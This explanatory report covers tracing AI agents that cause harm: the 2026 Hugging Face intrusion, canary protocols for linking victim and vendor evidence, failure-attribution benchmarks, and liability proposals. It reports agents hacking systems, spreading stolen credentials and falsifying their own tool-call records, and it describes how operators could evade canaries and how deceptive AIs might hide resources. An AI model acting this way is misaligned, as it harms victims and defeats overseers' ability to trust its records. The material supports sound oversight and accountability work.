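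On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system that worked from many short-lived machines. The company used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and worked out what the attackers had done and which credentials they had touched. But it didn't know which model the attackers were using, or whether a vendor hosted it.

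Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its technical timeline (quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed.

The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking ability. The staff who dealt with Hugging Face after the announcement apparently had no idea of this. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI described how the two companies made the connection:

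- **17 July:** OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity by agents in its own tests. Nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its own investigation had also turned up the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.
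- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The connection was based on the credentials, the outside account and the server name, which all appeared in both companies' evidence. It was made four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and only because OpenAI got in touch about leaked credentials.

When an unknown agent causes harm, the evidence is split between the victim and the model's vendor. The victim sees the agent's actions and network traffic, but not the session or account behind them. The vendor has the sessions and accounts, but it sees only calls to its model and doesn't know which of them led to the harm. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out that investigators can already connect the two sets of evidence using company records and legal orders. They worry that this takes a separate investigation across several organisations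 for each case, which will be too slow if agents cause many incidents.

### Which model, and how many agents

OpenAI (2026) initially attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and a more capable unreleased one. In its August report, it said the unreleased model, an internal research prototype, was mainly responsible. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, which included repeating a technique other agents had found and copying small amounts of private data.

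Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. It couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models.

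These figures came from OpenAI's records rather than from the agents' writing style. The agents left one another messages on a shared board. A text search for the board's name and the characters that began each message found 1,196 transcripts. To check for missing agents, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had created each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

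METR counted each run of the test as an agent, which gave about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face, which could not see where one run ended and another began, had described the intruder in its technical timeline as "an autonomous AI agent".

Even with this access, METR sometimes had trouble working out who had done what. It first thought "PHASEONE", a name that appeared in many messages, was a stage of a project, and later learned that it was an agent. Most transcripts were missing some activity, and none gave the time of each action, so METR had to estimate the times. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own tool calls. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler falsification.

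### How the canary protocol works

Chocron and colleagues propose a quicker way to connect a victim's evidence with a vendor's. An investigator plants a canary, distinctive content that the agent will read and pass to its model, and the vendor then searches its logs for the canary. Unlike identifiers issued in advance, this method requires nothing from the agent's operator.

The investigator has to be someone whom vendors recognise, such as a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider. Suppose an agent is sending the harbour's online help desk thousands of questions an hour about berths, and the harbour can't tell whose agent it is. The harbour asks its hosting company's abuse team for help. The team then follows five steps:

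1. **Choose a signal.** The team generates a random reference code, HB-4K9T2X.
2. **Place it.** The help desk includes the code in its next reply, as an enquiry number.
3. **Record the time.** The agent receives the reply at 10:42:07. The team allows a minute either side for delays and for clocks that disagree.
4. **Ask the vendors.** The team sends the code and the two-minute window to every vendor that takes part. Each vendor searches the text that its models received in that window, without showing the team any unrelated logs.
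5. **Review the candidates.** Claude's vendor finds the code in one session, under the account of the ferry company's contractor. It can warn the contractor, limit or suspend the account, or pass the result to the investigator.

With several signals, more than one session may match to some degree, so the vendor returns a ranked list.

The signal is harder to place if the agent only makes contact on its own initiative, because the investigator has to predict where it will go next. It may keep returning to one page, work through a list of employees, or choose targets of a particular kind. An alert on a planted file can show when someone opened it. If the investigator guesses wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search misses the agent.

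Unlike canaries, which are placed in what an agent reads, watermarks are embedded in what it writes. A watermark could identify the account if each account has its own watermarking key, although Chocron and colleagues argue that it can at best identify the model. Even with separate keys, an intrusion may leave too little text to carry a watermark.

### Exact text and meaning

The harbour's code is a lexical canary, which the vendor finds by searching for the exact text. Six random letters or digits can form about 2.2 billion codes, so if a million other sessions each contained such a code, the chance that any of them matched by coincidence would be about 0.05%.

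In Chocron and colleagues' tests, the search found every planted code that reached the model. But ordinary software can lose a code before then. Speech recognition may transcribe it incorrectly, a browsing tool may remove it from a page, and an agent may drop it when summarizing older messages in a long conversation. Codes in visible text or filenames generally survived better than codes hidden in a page's technical data. When a language model extracted a page's content first, the most durable visible codes still survived more than 60% of the time.

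A semantic canary relies on meaning, style or structure instead of exact words. In a phone call, it might be the caller's mood or how the caller frames a problem. On a web page, it might be the layout or purpose. These properties can survive a summary or translation, and the vendor uses a classifier to detect them.

Chocron and colleagues built a list of possible signals by having a language model suggest properties that suited the setting. They measured how often each property appeared in 500 ordinary texts and dropped the rarest and the most common. For each trace, the investigator secretly picks a few properties at random from the list, and a language model works them into the text the agent will read.

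### Requiring several signals to match

A single semantic canary, such as an angry caller or a page that sells something, usually matches too many sessions to identify one. The investigator therefore plants *k* canaries, and the vendor reports any session in which it detects at least *m* of them.

If each of five properties appears in 10% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others, all five appear together in 0.1⁵ of those sessions, or 1 in 100,000. But a search that requires all five may miss the session that contains them, because the classifier may fail to detect one. The table shows the trade-off if the classifier detects each planted signal 95% of the time.

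| Signals required | Ordinary sessions that match, per 100,000 | Chance of finding the marked session |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 856 | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 46 | 97.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 77.4% |

Real properties tend to occur together, so false matches are more common than this estimate suggests. For example, a page that sells something is more likely than other pages to have both a persuasive tone and a list of prices. When Chocron and colleagues required all five signals on web pages, 2.0% of ordinary pages matched, or 2,000 in 100,000. Some of the excess may also be due to properties that appeared on more than 10% of pages.

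### Detection and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings. For communication agents, they generated 200,000 artificial conversations and planted signals in the human side of some. For web agents, they marked pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. For cyber agents, they had a small model attempt 15 hacking exercises on pages that contained the signals.

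| Setting | Signals required | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

The cyber results are the least precise because their false-match rates come from only 150 unmarked sessions. Small samples may also explain why the stricter rule appeared to find slightly more of the marked sessions.

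Even a 1.5% false-match rate produces many wrong matches because it applies to every session in the time window. If 10,000 conversations were active, the 3-of-5 rule would return about 150 wrong ones along with the right one. For web agents, the 4-of-5 rule would return about 1,060 wrong ones. The strictest communication rule in the table would reduce the wrong matches to about 20, but it would miss the right conversation about a fifth of the time.

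Ranking helps by placing a session with all five signals above one with three. Chocron and colleagues compare the result to security alerts, which people review before acting on them. The investigator could also plant a second, freshly chosen set of signals in the same conversation. If the errors were independent, only about 2 of the 150 innocent conversations would match again. In practice more might, because a long conversation has more chances to contain any given property.

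The detection rates for web and cyber agents may be overstated, because the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more text to analyze. Chocron and colleagues did not compare texts of equal length. They also did not test the protocol on a vendor's real logs, where conversations are likely to be more varied than artificial ones from a single small model.

An operator who wants to avoid attribution can alter what the agent reads before the vendor's model receives it. Exact codes offer little protection against this. Semantic canaries resisted general rewording well on web pages and in the cyber exercises, but less well in conversations. When the operator knew the full list of possible signals, the 3-of-5 rule missed most of the marked conversations.

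Chocron and colleagues defend against tampering by choosing signals that the agent needs for its work, so that removing them makes it perform worse. In their tests, removing signals deprived agents of useful information and made them fail more of the hacking exercises. But these tests used more signals than the main detection tests, so they don't show what an operator would lose by defeating the 3-of-5 rule.

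### When a search finds nothing

An empty result doesn't clear anyone, because the agent may never have read the canary, or its software may have dropped it. The agent may also run on a model that its operator hosts privately, as the contractor's Qwen subagent does, in which case no vendor has a record of it. The search can cover open models that a company hosts for customers, but only if that company keeps logs and takes part.

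The vendor must also still have the records. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor keeps the input, output, time, session and account for every call, at least for a while. Semantic searches may depend on a temporary store of data for the classifier, so a late request could fail even if the vendor still has the account's billing details. METR had difficulty with missing times, which shows that a vendor's research records may not meet these requirements.

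The protocol might not have solved the Hugging Face case either. Hugging Face could have planted a random code in a file the intruders were likely to open, but it would have had to send the code to OpenAI without knowing OpenAI was involved. OpenAI would then have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator in that case, so it would have been searching for evidence against itself. Chocron and colleagues' design assumes that the vendor is honest. An investigator who never sees the logs can't tell an honest "no match" from a false one. An outside review only partly helps, since METR worked from data that OpenAI selected, though it could ask for more, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR said that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

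Vendors need to be able to trust investigators too. Someone who could plant a code on a political website and ask which accounts had read it could use the answers for surveillance. Chocron and colleagues therefore want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests, and keep a record for auditors.

### From a session to an agent

A match shows that text containing the canary reached a model in a particular session, but not that the session's agent did the harm. If the harbour put its code on a public page, a tourist's assistant that read the page in the same two minutes would also match. A match on a code sent in a private reply to the troublesome agent is much stronger evidence.

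Agents that share information can also spread a canary. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found working credentials and posted them on the message board for hundreds of other agents. A code planted beside those credentials could have appeared in the sessions of agents that never accessed Hugging Face. If the vendor had accurately recorded when the code appeared in each session, those times might have shown which session had it first.

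The ferry company's orchestrator and its Claude subagent share a session in the vendor's log, so a match there could mean that either of them read the harbour's reply. The vendor may be able to tell which one did by finding the first call that contained the code and checking the instructions sent with it. But if the Qwen subagent read the reply on its private server and passed it to the orchestrator, the first call containing the code in the vendor's log would be the orchestrator's, and the vendor would identify the wrong agent.

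The account may not show whether the agent was acting for the ferry company or the hotel, because the contractor works for both and may use one account. If the contractor bought access through a reseller, the vendor's records would lead only to the reseller, which would have to search its own records. Once the vendor has found the contractor, the contractor's logs may show which subagent contacted the harbour and who gave it the job.

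## Finding which agent caused a failure

A complete log with accurate names shows which agent took each step, but not which step made the job go wrong. Suppose the harbour announces that tomorrow's 08:15 ferry will leave at 08:45, and the ferry company's agents update the timetable in three steps:

1. The planner (the orchestrator) tells the Claude subagent to find the new time in the harbour's notice.
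2. The worker (the Claude subagent) misreads the notice and reports 08:30.
3. The checker (the Qwen subagent) compares the report with the notice, misses the mistake and publishes 08:30.

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a multi-agent system to fail. A search of the log for the agent that published the false time will find the checker, although the worker made the original mistake. To find the cause, an investigator has to work out what information each step relied on. Nian and colleagues point out in *Auditable Agents* that a record of what each step did doesn't include this.

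*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a real mistake of this kind. A program correctly calculated that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest apart of all the US presidents' birthplaces. An agent then misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that pair went into the final answer.

### The decisive error

Most researchers use a definition from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Everything before that step stays the same, and later steps respond to the correction:

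*i*\* = min {*i* : correcting step *i* alone makes the run succeed}

In the ferry example, correcting either step 2 or step 3 would have put the right time on the timetable. The decisive error is therefore step 2, and the worker is the responsible agent.

Who&When contains 184 failed runs, 126 from teams of agents that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Three experts discussed each log until they agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step. They judged what a correction would have done and did not rerun the system.

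The benchmark's creators tested three ways for a language model, acting as judge, to find the error:

- **Whole log:** The judge reads everything, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** The judge reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Repeated halving:** The judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again until one step remains. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions.

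The table shows the 2025 results for OpenAI's GPT-4o when the judge also had the correct answer to the task, as Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*

| Procedure | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Whole log | 54% | 12.5% | 55% | 5% |
| Step by step | 35% | 25.5% | 34% | 7% |
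| Repeated halving | 44% | 24% | 52% | 7% |

Reading the whole log found the right agent most often, but on the automatic teams it found the right step less often than random choice did. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, because an agent usually takes several steps. The Magentic-One logs are harder partly because they can be as long as 130 steps.

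Judges also blamed steps that only looked bad. In one Magentic-One run, an agent searched the web with an inaccurate description, and every later step relied on the wrong results. GPT-4o instead blamed a later attempt to open a file, where the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

### Rerunning the task

Ge and colleagues look for actions that keep appearing when a task fails. Their method, FAMAS, adapts a technique that programmers use to find faulty lines of code. It runs the failed task another 20 times, and a language model converts each log into a list of agents, actions and results, treating differently worded versions of the same action as one. Each action then gets a suspicion score, which starts from this formula:

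score = ½ × (failed runs with the action / all failed runs + failed runs with the action / all runs with the action)

Suppose 12 of the 21 runs fail. A badly worded search appears in ten of the failures and one success, so it scores ½ × (10/12 + 10/11), or 0.87. A planning step that appears in every run scores ½ × (12/12 + 12/21), or 0.79. The search is therefore more suspicious, even though the planning step appears in more failures. FAMAS also adjusts for actions an agent repeats within the failed run and for how active each agent is. These adjustments raised its step accuracy on Magentic-One from 24% to 41%.

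A diagnosis took about 105 minutes on average, and the investigator has to know which runs succeeded. The method also works poorly when a mistake happens only once. If the ferry company's worker reads the notice correctly in all 20 reruns, both its original misreading and the checker's approval of 08:30 will appear only in the failed run. Both then get the maximum basic score of 1, so the scores don't show which led to the other.

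### Training a model to find errors

Another approach is to do the rerunning in advance and train a model on the results. *AgenTracer* produced its training examples in two ways. Counterfactual replay changes a step in a failed run and lets the agents continue, to see whether the outcome changes. Fault injection puts a known error into a run. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the developers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 2,500 labelled failures. The trained model needs only the log of a new failure to analyse it. *AgenTracer* reports that this model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18 percentage points on Who&When.

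### Following the error through the log

Several newer methods need neither reruns nor special training. AgentRx checks whether the agents broke any requirements of the task or their tools. This can reveal an error, but an agent may correct it later, or it may not affect the result.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that works backwards from the wrong answer. A language model maps which steps used information from which others, then marks where an error entered and where later steps passed it on or corrected it. EMFA separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. It shortlists up to four steps and has the model judge whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. If several repairs would have worked, EMFA applies fixed rules,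 such as how to divide responsibility between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out, so its result then depends on a policy on blame as well as on what caused the failure.

BLADE focuses on handoffs, where one agent uses information from another. It assesses whether the receiving agent introduced an error, repeated an existing one or repaired it. Mapping the handoffs alone gave mixed results, but adding these assessments improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs that Guo and colleagues examined. BLADE runs on Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers.

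The table compares these methods on Who&When. It also includes CHIEF, which uses a map of causes to rank possible errors. Apart from FAMAS, none of the methods had the correct answer.

| Method | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the whole log | 60% | 16% | 48% | 5% |
| FAMAS | 56% | 24% | 62% | 41% |
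| AgenTracer | 64% | 37% | 64% | 21% |
| CHIEF | 69% | 46% | 72% | 29% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Jev reading the whole log | 64% | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| BLADE, using Jev | 67% | 54% | 59% | 31% |

Both better procedures and better models have helped. EMFA raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the automatic teams from 16% to 50%, but Jev reached 50% simply by reading the log. The differences between the leading methods are less certain because the benchmark is small. EMFA beat CHIEF at finding Magentic-One steps by two logs out of 58, and BLADE's four-point gain over Jev on the automatic teams is five logs out of 126.

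Even the best methods miss nearly half of the decisive steps in the automatic teams' logs and more than half in Magentic-One's logs. These methods are more useful for choosing which steps a person should read first than for deciding which agent to blame.

### Shortcuts in the tests

Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor with 12,326 failures. *Who&When Pro* creates each failure by replaying the beginning of a successful run, then injecting an error at a known step. BLADE found 81% of the faulty steps in the new benchmark's Magentic-One runs, compared with 31% in the original benchmark's Magentic-One runs, where the failures occurred naturally.

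The difference may arise partly because an injected error leaves other traces. Magentic-One's progress notes revealed the injected step in 636 of the 811 runs, so Guo and colleagues removed them before testing.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an even clearer clue in *Who&When Pro*'s runs of ALFAgent, which plays text games. The logs contained none of the agent's reasoning after the injected error. Simply choosing the last step with any reasoning, whatever its content, identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time.

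Small models trained on these runs learned to depend on this pattern, and their near-perfect scores were a sign of it. They scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 59% before the change and lost only four points.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether a proposed correction works, rather than relying on labels. They restore a simulated online shop's back office to its state just before the chosen step, substitute the new action and let the original agent continue. They do this five times with the correction and five times with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try anyway. If the correction leads to success in four of five runs and the original action in one of five, the correction scores 60 percentage points.

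The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points on 62 failures, though its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model repaired. Each run involved only one agent, so the models had to find a useful step to change but did not have to choose among agents.

A repair can also succeed at a step other than the decisive one. In the ferry example, replacing the checker's approval with a correction would earn a full score, even though the worker's error came first.

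### When the names are missing

All the methods in the table above read logs that name the agent behind each step. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian and colleagues removed those names by relabelling every AI agent in Who&When's transcripts as "Agent", then applied the three original procedures. They also tested whether keyed tracing with their watermark, Implicit Execution Tracing, could restore the identities. The table below shows how often the judge found the right agent.

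| Procedure | Names present | Names removed | Names removed, with keyed tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 54% | 4% | 24% |
| Step by step | 35% | 0% | 22% |
| Repeated halving | 44% | 0% | 22% |

The fall to almost zero results largely from the test's design, because a judge that sees only the name "Agent" can hardly give the right agent's name, even if it has found the right step. Numbering the agents consistently would have been a better test of how much a judge relies on their names.

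The comparison may also use two different judge models, so some of the fall could be due to the weaker one. The figures with names present match GPT-4o's 2025 results to two decimal places, but Nian and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, as their judge.

Keyed tracing clearly recovered some identities, but its 22–24% accuracy is below the 29% achieved by choosing at random from a list of the agents. It improved step accuracy only slightly, from 10% to 15% for the step-by-step procedure and by about one point for the other two, so diagnosing a failure takes much more than knowing who wrote each passage.

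In another test, Nian and colleagues kept the names but joined all the messages and split the text again at random points. The judge then found the right agent 25% to 34% of the time, or 35% to 37% with keyed tracing.

### When several agents are at fault

Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 failed runs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the job. For example, an expert might blame the ferry company's planner for not telling the worker to quote the notice word for word. If that omission counts as an error, and quoting would have prevented the misreading, the planner's step becomes the decisive error.

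The researchers conclude that models score low on Who&When mainly because it accepts only one right answer. When they asked models for several diagnoses of the same failure, the answers matched the range of expert opinion well. However, disagreement among experts doesn't make all of their opinions correct. A replay could rule out a proposed cause by showing that the run still fails after that step is corrected.

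Different rules can assign responsibility differently, even when everyone agrees on who made which mistake. Under the decisive-error rule, the responsible mistake is the earliest one whose correction would have been enough to prevent the failure. Under a but-for test, a mistake is a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. In the ferry example, the false time would not have appeared if either the worker had read the time correctly or the checker had caught the error, so both mistakes are causes under the but-for test.

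The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, can divide the blame among the agents. It starts with every agent acting correctly, then adds the mistakes one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the agent whose mistake makes the run fail gets all the blame, and an agent's share is its average over all the orders. In the ferry example, the run fails when the second mistake is added, whichever one that is. The worker and the checker each come second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the blame.

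Now suppose the planner also sends the worker an outdated notice. Correcting only one of the two mistakes would not help, because the worker would either misread the current notice or accurately report an outdated time. A careful checker would still have caught the problem by looking at the harbour's website.

There are now six possible orders. The checker's mistake makes the run fail in the four orders where it comes second or third. In the other two, it comes first, and the run fails at the next mistake, which is the planner's in one order and the worker's in the other. The checker's share is therefore two-thirds, and the planner and the worker have one-sixth each. The table adds a third case, in which the planner and the worker make the same mistakes in a system without a checker.

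| Rule | Worker and checker err | Planner, worker and checker err | Planner and worker err, no checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | Worker | Checker | Nobody |
| But-for test | Worker and checker | Checker | Nobody |
| Shapley shares | Worker 1/2, checker 1/2 | Checker 2/3, planner 1/6, worker 1/6 | Planner 1/2, worker 1/2 |

The worker and the checker each behave the same way in the first two cases, but under the decisive-error rule, the planner's extra mistake in the second case shifts all the blame from the worker to the checker. In the third case, both agents make a mistake that is enough by itself to cause the failure, so correcting only one would not prevent it. A benchmark that requires one decisive error has no right answer for such a run.

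Shapley shares handle all three cases, but they measure an agent's effect on the outcome rather than how careless it was. They also depend on how well an agent would have done its job without the mistake. Suppose a careful checker would catch the worker's misreading only 80% of the time. In the first case, the worker's mistake alone would then cause a failure 20% of the time. The worker's share would be the average of 20% and 100%, or 60%, and the checker's share would be 40%.

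An investigator can estimate such rates by replaying the run with different combinations of mistakes corrected. According to Canale and Soulis, a method called Causal Agent Replay already calculates Shapley shares for steps that interact, though its developers validated it only on synthetic models. The number of combinations doubles with each additional mistake, from eight for three mistakes to 1,024 for ten, and each combination needs several replays because agents don't behave the same way every time.

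## Who is held responsible, and on what evidence

Suppose the ferry company's agents publish a false sailing time and forty passengers miss the boat. The contractor wants to know which subagent made the mistake in order to fix it. The passengers want compensation, which they can't get from a subagent that owns nothing and ran for two minutes. Legal scholars disagree about whether a court would ever need to identify the subagent.

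### Holding people and companies responsible

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, treat AI programs as technologies that people use, so they ask which people should answer for the harm. They worry about laws that depend on intent, such as US defamation law, which requires a public figure to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a public figure, perhaps nobody had that state of mind. Ayres and Balkin would use objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

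They describe three ways a person or company could be liable:

- **Acting through an agent.** The ferry company answers for what its agents do on its behalf, and it can't claim a lower duty of care because it used an AI instead of a clerk.
- **Careless design, training or supervision.** The contractor is liable if a reasonable contractor would have tested the fact-checkers more thoroughly.
- **Hosting a risky program.** A company that offers an AI program to others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use.

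If the passengers sue the ferry company for what its agents did, they don't have to identify the subagent. A claim of carelessness may require evidence about the subagent, because the contractor may be at fault if it wrote a prompt instructing the subagent to guess, and the model's developer may be at fault if the model often misreads clear notices. So even a court that punishes only humans may need evidence about individual agents to decide which human is at fault.

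An Australian parliamentary committee also recommends that the law be able to hold a person or company accountable when agents carry out tasks for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible. This is Recommendation 22 of its final report, tabled on 24 November 2026, as paraphrased in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026). *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (Dynamic Business) reports that none of the committee's more than 40 recommendations is law yet.

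In Britain, the debate is about which company should be liable. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that AI developers are too free to pass liability to businesses that deploy their systems, which often have less power and are worse placed to prevent harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

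All of this assumes that someone can find a responsible human. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan tested five legal doctrines (agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability) on three kinds of deployment: one firm builds and deploys the agent, one known firm builds it and another deploys it, or nobody can identify the builder or the deployer. All five doctrines fail in the last case because there is no one to hold liable.

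Rajagopalan doesn't think making the agent a legal person would solve this. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but each acted through human officeholders whom a court could question and replace. Rajagopalan instead proposes rules modelled on those for aircraft, ships and driverless cars, including registration, proof of financial responsibility and a way to suspend the agent. Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly conclude in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing an agent's conduct serves the practical purpose of personhood without giving the agent that status.

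### The case for sanctioning the agent

Arbel and colleagues accept that humans should often pay, but they also want thick identity, so that courts can sanction the agent itself. An agent's owner may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even a careful owner can't check every decision, since avoiding that work is the reason for using an agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that making the owner pay deters nothing if preventing the harm wasn't feasible.

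That last point is too strong, because an owner who must pay for unforeseeable harm has a reason to use fewer agents or buy insurance, and the victim gets compensation. The decisions that Ayres and Balkin think the law should regulate include whether to use AI at all. So the disagreement is partly about how much an owner's caution can achieve when the owner knows little about what the agent will do.

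Corrections can also be applied to the wrong system. If the Qwen subagent invented the sailing time, retraining Claude won't keep the subagent from inventing another. Arbel and colleagues see a similar problem in SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to assess the risk of a model evading human control. The law provides no method for attributing an evasion when millions of instances run from the same weights.

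### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a type of AI-run company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its human owners would have to be identifiable.

For the ferry company's agents, it might work like this:

1. The ferry company registers an A-corp, which receives a unique number, and puts money into it.
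2. The orchestrator receives the A-corp's private key, which lets it take any action the A-corp may legally take.
3. The orchestrator gives each subagent a token with narrower powers. One may read harbour notices, another may edit tomorrow's sailings, and a third may spend up to $100.
4. Each subagent presents its token when it acts. The timetable database checks the digital certificate and the limits, without needing to know which model or instance is using it.
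5. If something goes wrong, an investigator traces the token back to the key, the A-corp and its owner.

The technology resembles delegated credentials, but the legal effect is new. Anything an AI does with the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's act, even if a subagent ignored its instructions. The A-corp could not argue that the subagent acted outside its job, as an ordinary company sometimes can about an employee, because the law would not recognise the subagent as a separate party to blame. An act without a certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's.

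The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could still reach the owners' personal assets if the owners underfunded the A-corp, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. Owners who ordered the harm or negligently created the AI that caused it would also remain liable.

### Whether AIs would sort themselves by goals

A certificate connects an act to an A-corp, but thick identity requires the AIs inside it to share a coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues claim the AIs would come to share such goals without anyone outside having to discover what those goals are.

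They argue that an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and that whoever holds the A-corp's key can lose both by sharing it with an AI that wants something else. Suppose one Claude instance wants to book a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second compare taxi prices but not buy tickets. It would grant broader powers only as it became more confident that their goals were compatible.

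Some keyholders will misjudge this, and Arbel and colleagues rely on competition to remove their A-corps. An A-corp whose managers spend on conflicting projects will run out of money and stop operating. The surviving A-corps should be those whose managers share goals, so a fine on the A-corp would hinder the goals of the AIs that control it.

The argument is plausible for a long-lived business run by capable agents, but Arbel and colleagues support it mainly by analogy with human companies. They also offer an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. The simulation helps show that penalties can influence an AI's choices, but it doesn't show that groups of AIs would sort themselves by goals.

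Human companies are also an awkward precedent, because many survive for decades even though their managers disagree and their employees care mostly about their wages. Competition rewards companies that control such conflicts well enough to make money. An A-corp could likewise survive even if its AIs have different goals, or it could survive by causing harm that nobody traces to it.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. An AI may not know its own goals, and even if it does, it has no special insight into another model's goals. AIs might also create a new A-corp for every instance, although registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this. Most seriously, an owner who dislikes how the AIs use the money can take it out and close the A-corp. A fine then costs the owner money that the AIs might never have been able to use. Arbel and colleagues reply that an owner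 might let successful AIs spend some of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

Fines have two further limits. A subagent whose only goal is to update tonight's timetable loses nothing if the A-corp pays a fine next month. An A-corp also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose one with $2,000 could gain $500 from a harmful act, with a one in five chance of being caught. Its expected loss is at most $400, so the act is still profitable. Requiring more capital or insurance would help, but that means relying on the owner again.

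### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that fines deter people because people feel fear and loss, which AIs may not feel. Arbel and colleagues answer that they need only the behavioural claim that an AI pursuing a goal will tend to avoid actions that make the goal harder to reach. This reply is sound, but it makes the proposal depend on how consistently AIs pursue goals and whether they learn about the penalties.

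Another objection is that A-corps would help a deceptive AI, which could behave well until it had collected enough resources to do harm. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts could see and confiscate those held by an A-corp. Other A-corps that benefit from a stable legal system would also have reason to resist the deceptive AI. The reply is weaker if the AI hides some of its resources.

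A-corps might also help AIs gain control of much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues expect AI's economic importance to grow regardless, and say governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They also cite Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar who would ban businesses run by algorithms on the grounds that they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues think registration and human ownership would instead make A-corps a way to prevent crime.

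Criminals could choose not to register. A certificate requirement would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they did not need its permission. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough. They suggest shutting unregistered agents out of the legitimate financial system and making businesses that fail to check credentials jointly liable. That could make it hard for a rogue agent to open a bank account, but it would not make a stolen password harder to use.

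### When the culprit is one of a group

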